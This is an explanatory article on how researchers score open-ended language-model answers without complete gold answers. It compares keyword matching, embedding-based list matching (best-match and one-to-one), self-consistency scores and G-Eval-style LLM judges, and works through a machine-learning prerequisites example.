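# Scoring open-ended language model answers without gold answers: embedding similarity, keyword matching, LLM judges and expert panels

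## Why open-ended answers are hard to score

An open-ended question has many acceptable answers, or one answer that people can word in many ways. Large language models (LLMs) answer far more of these questions than anyone could mark by hand, so researchers look for scores that a computer can calculate. Most of these scores compare the model's answer with something a person wrote in advance. This works well for multiple-choice tests but badly when the question asks for a list of concepts, because a good list from a model may share few or no words with a good list from an expert.

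*How Well Do LLMs Predict Prerequisite Skills?* (Le and Abel, 2025) illustrates the problem with the question of what a student should know before starting machine learning. Experts might name linear algebra, probability theory, calculus and programming basics. A model might name linear algebra, probability and statistics, coding fundamentals and data structures. Most teachers would probably call the model's list decent but obviously missing calculus.

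To put a number on this, researchers treat the experts' list as the reference list and count how many concepts match. Precision is the share of the model's concepts that match something on the reference list. Recall is the share of the reference concepts that the model found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that F1 is at most twice the smaller of precision and recall. A model therefore cannot earn a high F1 by naming one safe concept, which gives low recall, or by naming everything it can think of, which gives low precision.

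The scores depend on what counts as a match. Under exact match, two concepts match only if they are the same string after a program standardizes details such as capitalization and punctuation. Only linear algebra matches, which is one concept out of four on each side, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.25. If a reader also accepts "coding fundamentals" for programming basics and "probability and statistics" for probability theory, all three scores rise to 0.75. If the same reader also considers data structures a sensible prerequisite, precision rises to 1, recall stays at 0.75 and F1 rises to 0.86.

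Part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.86 comes from differences in wording, which a better method of comparing phrases could fix. That would not help with "data structures", because the experts' list has no equivalent item.

### Gold answers, incomplete lists and no reference at all

Some questions have a gold answer, which everybody treats as the complete and only standard of correctness. For example, the gold answer to "What is the capital of Wisconsin?" is "Madison". Wording can still make these answers hard to score. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that "Madison" and "The capital is Madison" are different strings.

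Exact match can greatly understate a system's accuracy. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) had people judge 12 systems' answers to 301 factual questions from a standard benchmark. Without worked examples in its prompt, InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6 percent under exact match and 71.4 percent under human judgment. More than half of the correct answers that string matching missed meant the same as a gold answer. With worked examples, InstructGPT ranked second-last under exact match and first under human judgment. These systems are long out of date, but the scoring errors came from the matching rule.

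Other questions have a reference list that covers only some of the good answers. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Name three cities in Europe", to which two correct answers may have no city in common. Questions about the prerequisites of machine learning or the weaknesses of a scientific paper have the same problem. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) uses language models to find weaknesses that papers leave unmentioned. It scores its results against known weaknesses taken from peer reviews and from later papers that cite the work. These lists have a median of four weaknesses per paper and are probably incomplete.

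When a question has several correct answers and the key lists only some of them, scores come out too low, even if the scorer recognizes paraphrases well. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) makes this point about scoring by language model. Missing answers are also harder for reviewers to notice than wrong ones, because there is no entry to check. When Chen and colleagues planted both kinds of error in answer keys, language models that reviewed the keys caught the wrong entries six to seven times as often as the missing ones. The ratio may well differ for human reviewers, but the same reason seems to apply to them.

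Finally, some questions have no reference answer. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day*, a paper from 2000 about an automatic scorer called Qaviar, left open whether any list of topics could serve as an answer key for "What are the arguments for and against gun control?" A request for an original metaphor is a clearer case, because an answer that matched a prepared one would hardly be original.

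A similarity score needs a reference to compare the answer with, so it suits questions whose reference list is incomplete. It gives partial credit for concepts similar to those on the list, which helps only to the extent that good unlisted concepts resemble the listed ones. Human raters and language model judges can also use a reference list, but they don't need one, so they can score questions that have no reference.

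### Keyword matching and its repairs

Keyword matching covers every score that depends on shared strings. It takes little compute and gives the same result each time. Exact match, the strictest version, almost never accepts a wrong answer. *CLEV* (2025), a paper on scoring by a vote among several language models, found that exact match had false positives of 0 to 0.7 percent across its question sets, but false negatives (correct answers marked wrong) of 17.0 to 34.7 percent. The older fixes all loosen the matching rule to try to recover those correct answers.

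Stemming cuts off word endings so that "algorithm" and "algorithms" match. Substring matching accepts any answer that contains the gold answer, usually after the program has removed punctuation and very common words. It accepts "The capital is Madison" when the gold answer is "Madison". It still rejects "six" when the gold answer is "6", an example from *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024).

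Word overlap goes further and gives partial credit. It treats each phrase as a bag of words and computes F1 over the words. "Probability and statistics" has three words and "probability theory" has two, with one in common, so precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. For the machine-learning list the three rules give:

| Model's concept | Closest expert concept | Exact match | Substring match | Word overlap |
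|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear algebra | linear algebra | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| probability and statistics | probability theory | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| coding fundamentals | programming basics | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| data structures | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stemming changes nothing in the table. Word overlap helps a little, but its scores have little to do with meaning. "Number theory", which few people would call a prerequisite of machine learning, scores 0.5 against "probability theory", higher than "probability and statistics". Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) describe the same problem in longer texts in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*. In their example, a summary of the Apollo 11 mission puts the landing on Mars but otherwise copies the reference wording. It scores higher on ROUGE, a common family of overlap measures, than a correct summary in different words.

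A person can instead pick the words that matter and look only for those. With "probability" as the keyword instead of "probability theory", the model's list would have two matches out of four. But an answer can contain a keyword and still miss the point, as "You can start machine learning without any calculus" does with "calculus". Rudd and colleagues warn that an answer that merely repeats the question may score well. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, counts an answer as correct when it contains the gold answer, and concedes that this rule gives credit to "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the gold answer is Hopper. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) includes a similar case, an answer that names both Ernest Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald as the writer of *The Great Gatsby*.

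Keywords also miss good answers. One question put to Qaviar was why the sect leader David Koresh wanted a typewriter from the FBI. One correct answer was that he wanted to record his revelations, and another was that he wanted to write them. The key would need both verbs, and another system's answer might use "transcribe". Even cleaning up the text before matching can remove correct answers. A program that ignores capitals and drops common words such as "in" will drop "IN", the postal code for Indiana and a correct answer to "Where is South Bend?"

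### Embeddings, LLM judges and rater panels

Embedding methods compare vectors instead of strings. An embedding is a vector, a long list of numbers, that a model assigns to a text. The model is trained to give similar vectors to texts that people use in similar ways. Rudd and colleagues give the example of "Moon" and "lunar", which should be close together, with "Mars" and "Martian" further from both.

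The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect the result. The method can compare lists as a whole or concept by concept.

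Two answers can have similar embeddings but different meanings. For example, people use "car" and "bus" in similar sentences, but "bus" is wrong when the correct answer is "car". In the *CLEV* experiments, scoring by embeddings recovered many correct answers that exact match had missed, but on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, its false positives ranged from 17.7 to 29.7 percent.

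An LLM judge is a language model that is prompted to grade another model's answer. G-Eval (2023) is one example. A rater panel is a group of experts or paid crowdworkers whose ratings serve as the standard. Panels are slow and expensive, so many projects have turned to LLM judges. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, chose LLM judges over word overlap and BERTScore, an embedding-based measure, on the grounds that a judge can use knowledge of the world in the comparison.

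Researchers still use a mix of scoring methods. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in machine-written text, a field where researchers constantly have to judge whether answers are right. They counted LLM judges in 26 papers, word overlap in 19, exact or near-exact matching in 14, semantic similarity in 11 and human labels in only 6. Of the 61 papers with automatic scoring, 14 checked the scores against human judgment.

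### How researchers test a metric

A metric is usually checked by correlating its scores with people's ratings of the same answers. The three common correlation coefficients all run from −1 to 1. Pearson's r divides the covariance of the two sets of scores by the product of their standard deviations, and it is high when the points lie near a rising straight line. Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so only the order of the scores matters. When there are no ties, Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of answers that people and the metric put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, with the difference divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose people rank three answers A, B, C and the metric ranks them A, C, B. Two pairs are in the same order and one is not, so τ is 1/3, while ρ is 0.5.

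A metric's correlation with human ratings also depends on how the scores are grouped. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, distinguish several groupings. An item-level correlation measures how well the metric and the human raters agree on which of a single model's answers are better, averaged over models. A system-level correlation compares metric and human scores after averaging each model's scores over all questions. The system-level figure can be high even if the metric is unreliable on single answers, because errors in both directions cancel in the average. It also rests on few data points, since most studies include at most a few dozen models. On a well-known set of rated summaries, Gao and colleagues found that no two of 12 combinations of grouping and coefficient ranked the competing metrics in quite the same way.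 A statement that a metric "correlates at 0.6 with humans" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which grouping and coefficient were used.

Human ratings make a sensible standard only if the raters agree with each other, and raw percentages of agreement can flatter them. Two raters who each accept 90 percent of answers at random will agree 82 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

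α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Two raters who score at random get a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a negative value means the raters disagree more than they would by chance. For ratings on a numerical scale, the formula squares the differences, so a 1 against a 5 counts for much more than a 4 against a 5. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024) repeat the customary thresholds in *K-Alpha Calculator*: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, the two annotators disagreed on 202 of 1,490 answers, mostly on questions that were ambiguous, depended on the date or asked for a list.

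Cohen's d measures the gap between two groups of scores as the difference between their averages divided by the groups' pooled standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread within each group. If one model's answers average 0.60 and another's 0.50, d is 0.5 when the standard deviation is 0.20, and 2 when it is 0.05. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that Jacob Cohen, who proposed these labels, acknowledged that they were arbitrary. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* recommends comparing d with other effects in the same literature instead.

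## How embeddings compare two lists of concepts

Cosine similarity compares two vectors, but a list of prerequisites contains several phrases. To score a list, researchers have to choose what to embed (the whole list, each concept or each word) and how to combine the similarities into one number. The five main ways of doing this can give the same two lists quite different scores.

In the formulas, m is the number of concepts on the model's list, n is the number on the reference list, and s(p, r) is the similarity between a model's concept p and a reference concept r.

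### Whole-list similarity

The simplest method joins each list into one string, embeds both strings and takes the cosine. If f(x) is the embedding of x, then

whole-list similarity = cos(f(model's joined list), f(joined reference list))

Le and Abel compute this with Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence or short text into a vector. In the machine-learning example, the experts' four concepts form one string and the language model's four form another.

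The method takes little compute, since it needs only two embeddings per question, and nobody has to decide which concepts correspond. But it doesn't measure precision or recall. A score of 0.8 might mean that the model left out calculus, added something irrelevant or just used different words. Sentence-BERT normally averages the vectors of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, so one missing concept out of ten has little effect on the score. Two lists on the same subject may also score high when few of their concepts correspond.

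### BERTScore on the joined lists

BERTScore keeps a separate vector for each token. A language model such as BERT gives every token in the joined list a vector that depends on the words around it, so "linear" has one vector before "algebra" and another before "regression". BERTScore then matches each token in the model's list to the most similar reference token, and precision is the average of these similarities. Recall is the same average when each reference token is matched to the most similar token in the model's list. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

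In *KPEVAL*, a study of the short phrases that people use to index documents, Wu, Yin and Chang (2023) object that matching tokens obscures the meaning of each phrase. For example, the lists "linear algebra, programming" and "linear programming, algebra" contain the same words, although linear programming is a method of optimization and has little to do with writing code. The surrounding words change each token's vector somewhat, but the token still has an obvious match in the other list. However, Wu and colleagues also found that the order of the phrases hardly affects BERTScore, which is desirable when comparing lists.

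It isn't always clear what a study calculated when it reports a "BERTScore". Le and Abel describe it as a token-level comparison, but the formula they print is the best-match score, which compares whole skills.

### Best-match precision, recall and F1

For a best-match score, the program embeds every concept separately and compares each one with all the concepts on the other list. Each concept then gets the similarity of its closest counterpart:

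precision = (sum of the highest s(p, r) for each of the model's concepts) / m

recall = (sum of the highest s(p, r) for each reference concept) / n

F1 combines precision and recall as before. Wu and colleagues call the result SemF1. *Semantic F1 Scores* (Chochlakis, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction for labels of emotions and moral values. A 2022 metric for summaries has almost the same name, so it's worth checking which formula a paper uses.

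The table below uses invented similarities for the machine-learning example. A real embedding model would give other values.

| Model's concept | linear algebra | probability theory | calculus | programming basics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear algebra | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| probability and statistics | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| coding fundamentals | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| data structures | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

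Precision is the average of the highest value in each row, (1.00 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.79. Recall is the average of the highest value in each column, (1.00 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.81. F1 is 0.80.

This score looks reasonable, because a reader who accepts the two paraphrases would give 0.75 and one who also accepts data structures would give 0.86. But it contains two errors that partly cancel. Calculus gets too much credit, 0.60, even though the model never named it, because linear algebra is another branch of mathematics. Data structures, a good concept that isn't on the list, gets too little. It earns 0.50 for its resemblance to programming basics, while the more generous reader accepts it in full.

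Best-match F1 includes ordinary F1 as a special case, as Chochlakis and colleagues show. Suppose that only identical labels count as similar, so that s(p, r) is 1 when p and r are the same and 0 otherwise. The highest value in a row is then 1 if the concept is on the reference list and 0 if it isn't. If the lists share k concepts, precision is k/m, recall is k/n and

F1 = 2k / (m + n)

In the example, k is 1, so the exact-match score is 2/8 = 0.25. The part of the score above 0.25 comes from partial credit, and its size depends on how the researcher sets the similarities.

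One such setting is the scale. Cosines can be negative, so Chochlakis and colleagues convert them to the range from 0 to 1 by halving them and adding 0.5. Two unrelated concepts with a cosine of 0 then have a similarity of 0.5. If the values in the table were raw cosines, this step would raise the F1 from 0.80 to 0.90. They also suggest squaring or cubing similarities to make partial credit fall off faster. Squaring the values in the table lowers the F1 from 0.80 to 0.67. Because the same two lists can get such different scores, a best-match F1 of 0.80 means little unless the reader knows which embedding model and scaling were used.

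Researchers also need rules for scoring empty lists and for combining scores across questions. Chochlakis and colleagues give a score of 1 if both lists are empty and 0 if only one is. This rule matters in their collection of Reddit posts with moral labels, where most posts have no label. Averaging the F1 scores of all questions gives every question equal weight. Adding up the partial credits over all questions before computing a single F1 gives longer lists more weight.

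A more serious problem is that words with different meanings, such as "car" and "bus", can have close embeddings. Chochlakis and colleagues give the example of "doctor" and "patient", where a system that mixes them up in a medical task should get hardly any credit. For emotions, they could take some similarities from a psychological model that arranges emotions in a circle, rather than from text embeddings. Best-match F1 did well in synthetic tests where they knew the true similarities. Nobody has a comparable model of everything a student might need to learn before machine learning, so scores for open lists usually depend on text embeddings.

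### Counting matches above a threshold

One way to avoid giving calculus credit for its similarity of 0.60 is to set a threshold above that. A concept counts as matched if its highest similarity to a concept in the other list reaches the threshold, and otherwise it gets no credit. Precision is the share of the model's concepts that have a match, and recall is the share of the reference concepts that have one.

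With a threshold of 0.7, three of the four concepts on each side have a match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. These are the same scores as for the reader who accepts the two paraphrases. The result is easy to check because it comes with a list of matched and unmatched concepts.

The weakness is that everything depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
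| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a threshold of 0.90 the method is no better than exact match, and at 0.50 it finds nothing wrong with the model's list. The result at 0.55 is the most misleading, because its F1 of 0.86 equals the generous reader's even though the two disagree on two concepts. The reader accepted data structures and noticed that calculus was missing, while the method rejected data structures and counted calculus as covered.

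Researchers can choose a threshold by having people label a sample of pairs as matching or not. They need to repeat this for each embedding model, because a cosine of 0.7 may be high for one model and ordinary for another. No threshold can separate all the matches from the non-matches if some merely related concepts score higher than some paraphrases. Some projects therefore use embeddings only to find the most likely matches, then have an LLM judge decide whether each pair matches.

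### One-to-one matching

In the best-match score, linear algebra from the model's list is the closest match for two reference concepts, linear algebra and calculus. One-to-one matching instead pairs each of the model's concepts with at most one reference concept, and vice versa, so that the total similarity is as large as possible. The usual way to find these pairs is the Hungarian algorithm, which dates from 1955.

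Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TCellAlign*, use this method to score language models that read biology papers and list the types of T cell (a kind of immune cell) described there. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Embed every name on both lists separately.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every possible pair.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, T.
4. Divide T by m for precision and by n for recall, then combine them into F1.

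The last step simplifies to

F1 = 2T / (m + n)

For machine learning, the best pairing matches "linear algebra" with itself, "probability and statistics" with "probability theory", and "coding fundamentals" with "programming basics". "Data structures" and "calculus" are paired because they are the only concepts left. T is 1.00 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.30 = 2.95, and F1 is 0.74. Calculus now scores 0.30 instead of 0.60. It still gets some credit, though no teacher would match it with data structures, unless the researcher also removes pairs below a threshold.

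The formula limits the score of any list that is much too long or too short. Each pair can contribute at most 1, so F1 can't exceed twice the length of the shorter list divided by the lists' combined length. A list of forty concepts scored against a reference list of ten can reach at most 20/50 = 0.40, even if it includes all ten.

In the study by Xie and colleagues, four experts listed the T-cell types in each of seven papers. The language models scored between 0.83 and 0.90 against the experts' lists, and the experts scored 0.92 against each other, so the best model was about as close to the experts as they were to one another. Two fixed lists of standard names, used regardless of what the papers contained, scored 0.58 and 0.35. The lower score came from a list called TCell-43. If it has 43 names, as its label suggests, it could score at most 0.38 against an expert's list of ten, so its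 length would explain most of its low score. The 0.58 is therefore a better guide to how much credit a generic answer can get.

### The dispute over one-to-one matching

Chochlakis and colleagues argue that one-to-one matching ignores legitimate near matches. Suppose the model adds "introductory Python" to its list, with a similarity of 0.75 to "programming basics" and no more than 0.25 to anything else. Under best match, F1 stays at 0.80. Under one-to-one matching, F1 falls from 0.74 to 0.66 because "programming basics" is already matched to "coding fundamentals", so the new concept gets no credit but makes the list longer. Chochlakis and colleagues consider it unfair to treat "introductory Python" as a complete failure when it is nearly as close to the reference as "coding fundamentals" is.

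People who use one-to-one matching often want this result. *Can Language Models Employ the Socratic Method?* (Al-Hossami, Bunescu and colleagues, 2024) tested language models as programming tutors. For each point in a conversation, experienced instructors had written all the helpful questions they could think of, and the model had to produce its own list. The researchers used one-to-one matching so that a model couldn't raise its score by asking the same question in several ways. Their human graders also counted paraphrases as a single question.

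Suppose the model in the machine-learning example answers only "linear algebra". Its best-match precision is 1. Its recall is the average of the first row of the table, (1.00 + 0.45 + 0.60 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.58, because "linear algebra" is now the closest match for all four reference concepts.

| Scoring rule | F1 for all four concepts | F1 for "linear algebra" alone |
|---|---|---|
| Best match | 0.80 | 0.73 |
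| One-to-one matching | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Concepts from the same field resemble each other, so best-match F1 penalizes an answer that gives only one safe concept much less than ordinary F1 does. Squaring the similarities helps a little, with the full list then scoring 0.67 and the single concept 0.58.

Chochlakis and colleagues raise two further objections. One is that the Hungarian algorithm needs lists of equal length. This is a minor obstacle in practice, because a program can leave the surplus concepts unmatched and score them zero. The main disagreement is over whether zero is the right score for them.

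The other objection concerns a repaired version that pairs each leftover concept with its nearest neighbor. If the scores are combined with an ordinary average, a model can make up for a missed reference concept by adding many concepts close to one it has already found. If they are combined with a harmonic mean, which low values pull down sharply, a single miss lowers the score too much. These are good reasons to avoid the repaired version, but they don't apply to the plain one, where every surplus concept lowers precision.

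Plain one-to-one matching can also err in the opposite direction, by penalizing long lists too heavily. Al-Hossami and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason about the student's misconceptions before writing its questions. Of the four set-ups tested, this one received the highest F1 from graders, 45.9 percent on a sample of conversations. It came last on the full set, with 19.5 percent, when the scoring was automatic and used BERTScore to measure the similarity between individual questions. GPT-3.5 without the extra reasoning came first on the automatic score with 48.9 percent, although graders gave it only 22.2 percent.

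List length seems to explain much of the reversal. Precision is T/m and recall is T/n, so recall divided by precision gives the ratio of the model's list length to the reference list's length. For GPT-4 with the extra reasoning, recall was 64.8 percent and precision 12.6 percent, which suggests lists about five times as long as the instructors'. Al-Hossami and colleagues point to two other causes. The extra reasoning led to more questions that the instructors hadn't thought of, and the similarity measure missed some paraphrases. For example, "What should your code be doing" scored below 0.4 against "What do you expect your for loop to do?" Best match would not have penalized longer lists in this way, but it would have accepted repeated questions.

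The choice between one-to-one matching and best match depends on whether a second near match is a repetition or a useful detail, which varies with the question. If the task is to find separate weaknesses in a scientific paper, three versions of the same complaint should count once, which favors one-to-one matching. Best match is fairer if one list divides the subject more finely than the other. For example, a model that names "university mathematics" has arguably covered linear algebra, probability theory and calculus, but one-to-one matching would credit it with only one of them.

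### What happens when both rules score the same answers

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) computed both versions in *NORA*. They showed 12 models short first-person video clips and asked what the person wearing the camera could reasonably do next. Human annotators had written reference lists of about three actions each for 190 clips. The final score combines the actions with the facts and reasons a model gives for them.

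Li and colleagues made best-match scoring their default because the models' lists often contained paraphrases, overlapping actions and harmless differences in detail. Switching to one-to-one matching lowered every model's score, by 0.046 to 0.119. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 stayed in first and second place, but the order below them changed a lot.

| Model | Best-match score (rank) | One-to-one score (rank) |
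|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.385 (1) | 0.328 (1) |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.381 (2) | 0.299 (2) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.359 (3) | 0.279 (5) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.340 (4) | 0.221 (12) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.336 (7) | 0.290 (3) |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was only 0.55. Much of the disagreement comes from Qwen3-VL-30B, which fell from fourth place to last. Without it, the correlation would be about 0.75. The models in fourth to twelfth place were also within 0.023 of each other under best match. Even the smallest drop in score was twice that, so small differences between the drops could reorder them.

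For each model, the two rules mostly agreed on which clips it had handled better, with Spearman correlations between 0.66 and 0.94. The choice of rule therefore matters less for finding a model's weak answers than for ranking models of similar quality. The experiment had no human ranking of the models, so it can't show which rule's ranking is right.

Li and colleagues computed the similarities in this study with a cross-encoder rather than embeddings. A cross-encoder reads two phrases together and outputs a similarity score, so it has to run once for every pair, whereas an embedding model processes each phrase once and produces a vector that can be reused. The cross-encoder's scores agreed best with those of GPT-5.4, the reference scorer, although two embedding models ranked the systems in the same order. Using a cross-encoder doesn't affect the comparison of matching rules, because either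 rule works on any table of similarities.

Neither rule can give much credit to a good action that the annotators left out. Li and colleagues had a person check 216 actions with low or medium similarity scores. Some were unreasonable, but others were reasonable actions missing from the list or paraphrases that the scorer had failed to recognize. Correcting for the missing actions and unrecognized paraphrases raised the average action score of the checked answers from 0.319 to 0.360. Incomplete lists and scoring errors accounted for a noticeable minority of the low scores.

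### Comparing a model's answers with each other

Embeddings can also produce a score when no reference list exists. *CHECKEMBED* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) asks a language model the same question several times, without letting it see its earlier answers. It then embeds each answer as a whole and computes the cosine similarity of every pair. If the average similarity is high and the values vary little, the model is giving much the same answer each time.

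A model that has learned the answer should give similar responses each time it is asked, while one that hasn't should give varying responses. As a rule of thumb, Besta and colleagues suggest that an answer is very likely to be good if the average similarity between responses is above 0.9 and the standard deviation is below 0.05. One of their tasks was to extract terms and definitions from legal documents, which is close to listing concepts. In their examples, answers that were very similar to each other were also close to an answer prepared by a human expert.

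However, agreement is an imperfect guide to accuracy. On 238 machine-written passages based on Wikipedia articles, the Spearman correlation between the agreement score and accuracy as judged by human annotators was between 0.73 and 0.76, depending on the embedding model. When Besta and colleagues had GPT-4o insert between one and ten factual mistakes into summaries of legal articles, the scores fell clearly only when there were more than five, but in descriptions of scientific topics a single mistake was enough.

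A more basic limitation is that the method measures how much a model's answers vary, and a model can be wrong in the same way every time. It may repeat a common misconception from its training data in all ten answers. A model that always leaves calculus out of its list of machine-learning prerequisites would get a nearly perfect agreement score, and collecting more answers wouldn't help because they would omit calculus too. Setting the model to always choose the most likely next word would push agreement close to 1, whatever the quality of the answer.

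Low agreement can be just as misleading when a question has many good answers. If the question asks for three European cities, a model that names a different correct set each time would get a lower score than one that always says Paris, Rome and Cairo, even though Cairo is not in Europe.

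## How LLM judges score an answer

Embedding scores give "data structures" credit only for its similarity to something on the experts' list. An LLM judge can accept it without such a match, using what it learned in training about computer science and how people study it. The researcher still has to turn the judge's assessment into a number, and the best-known procedure for this is G-Eval (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023).

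### The G-Eval procedure

G-Eval rates one quality of a text at a time. Liu and colleagues tested it on summaries of news articles and on replies in conversations. To rate the coherence of a summary, it works as follows:

1. The researcher writes a short description of the task and defines coherence on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The researcher adds the heading "Evaluation Steps" and lets the language model write the steps. For coherence it wrote three: find the article's main topic and key points, check that the summary covers them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score.
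3. A program adds the article, the summary and a form with a blank for the coherence score, which the judge fills in.
4. The program looks up how probable each possible score was and takes the weighted average.

The steps, which Liu and colleagues call a chain of thought, are the same general instructions for every summary. The judge enters only a score on the coherence form, so it doesn't write out any reasoning about the particular summary.

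If the possible scores are s₁ to sₙ and the judge gives them the probabilities p(s₁) to p(sₙ), then

score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ

The same procedure could rate the machine-learning list for completeness. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to a score of 4 and 0.3 to a score of 5. The final score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1.

### Why the weighting breaks ties

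Liu and colleagues added the weighting because language models usually give whole numbers, even when the prompt asks for decimals, and often give the same one. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge may give most answers a 3. Many answers then tie, even when some are slightly better than others.

Suppose a second list gets probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 for the same three scores. The most likely score is 4 for both lists, but the weighted average is 4.1 for the first and 3.7 for the second. The judge gave the second list a lower probability of scoring 4 or better, and only the average reflects this.

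These small differences carry some information about quality. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, gave four judges pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. The average identified the preferred answer more accurately than the likeliest score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 9, its likeliest scores tied in 17 percent of the pairs on one benchmark. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figure was 35 percent. Within those tied pairs, the average was higher for the preferred answer 72 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 69 percent with Llama, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

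Some providers hide the probabilities. OpenAI didn't release them for GPT-4 in 2023, so Liu and colleagues had the model score each text 20 times at a temperature of 1, a setting at which it picks each score about as often as its probability implies. The share of runs that give a 4 then estimates the probability of a 4. In the example, the expected result is four 3s, ten 4s and six 5s, which again average 4.1. With only 20 runs, the standard error is about 0.16, so the average would often fall anywhere between 3.9 and 4.3. Halving the error would take 80 runs.

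The weighting also has less effect if the judge explains itself before giving a score. After writing an explanation, the judge tends to put nearly all the probability on the score that fits it. Wang and colleagues found that explaining first reduced the typical spread of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark from 10 percent of the scale's length to 4 percent. Dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the weighted average by 6.5 percentage points across the four judges, but nearly all of this gain came from the three small models, and GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points. A judge that always reasons before it answers probably gains little from the weighting.

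### G-Eval's original results

Liu and colleagues compared G-Eval with older metrics on SummEval, a collection of news summaries that people had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with the human ratings of individual summaries, averaged over the four qualities. UniEval is an earlier model trained to evaluate text.

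| Method | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (overlap of single words) | 0.192 |
| BERTScore | 0.225 |
| UniEval | 0.474 |
| GPT-4 asked for a score from 1 to 5, without criteria or steps | 0.479 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, without the evaluation steps | 0.500 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, without the weighting | 0.502 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4, complete | 0.514 |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 is several generations old, but they show that most of G-Eval's advantage came from the model. Simply asking for a score did as well as UniEval, and the criteria, steps and weighting together added 0.035 to the correlation. The weighting mattered more for the weaker GPT-3.5, raising its correlation from 0.346 to 0.401.

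The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the similarity scores. They measure how close a summary is to a reference summary, which has little to do with whether it is fluent. Relevance is closer to what a reference can measure, and there ROUGE-1 reached 0.326 and BERTScore 0.312, against 0.547 for G-Eval. The gap is still large, but the average over all four qualities makes similarity scores look worse at comparing content than they are.

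Kendall's τ, however, fell from 0.446 to 0.418 when Liu and colleagues switched on the weighting. They attribute the drop to ties. A tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement, and versions of τ that correct for ties also divide by a smaller total. A judge that ties the difficult pairs and orders only the easy ones can therefore get a higher τ than one that tries to order them all.

### Judging without a reference, against a reference and in pairs

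In the SummEval test, the judge saw the article and the summary but no reference summary. This is only one way of using a judge. Aguirre, Caso and colleagues (2025), in *A-VERT*, summarize the three types that Zheng and colleagues compared in 2023:

- **Judging without a reference.** The judge sees the question and one answer, and gives the answer a score.
- **Judging against a reference.** The judge also sees an answer that a person prepared.
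- **Pairwise comparison.** The judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

With pairwise comparison, the judge doesn't have to decide what a score of 4 means, but the result is a ranking instead of a score, and it takes many more calls. Comparing 12 models on one question takes 66 calls, one for each pair. Researchers usually show each pair in both orders, because judges can favor an answer for its position, and this doubles the total to 132. Scoring each answer separately would take 12 calls.

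Judging without a reference and pairwise comparison still work when the experts' reference list is incomplete. Neither method uses the list, so an answer missing from it, such as "data structures", isn't marked down for that reason. Judging against a reference works with an incomplete list only if the instructions state that other good answers exist. Otherwise the judge may treat the list as a gold answer and reject anything not on it, as keyword matching does.

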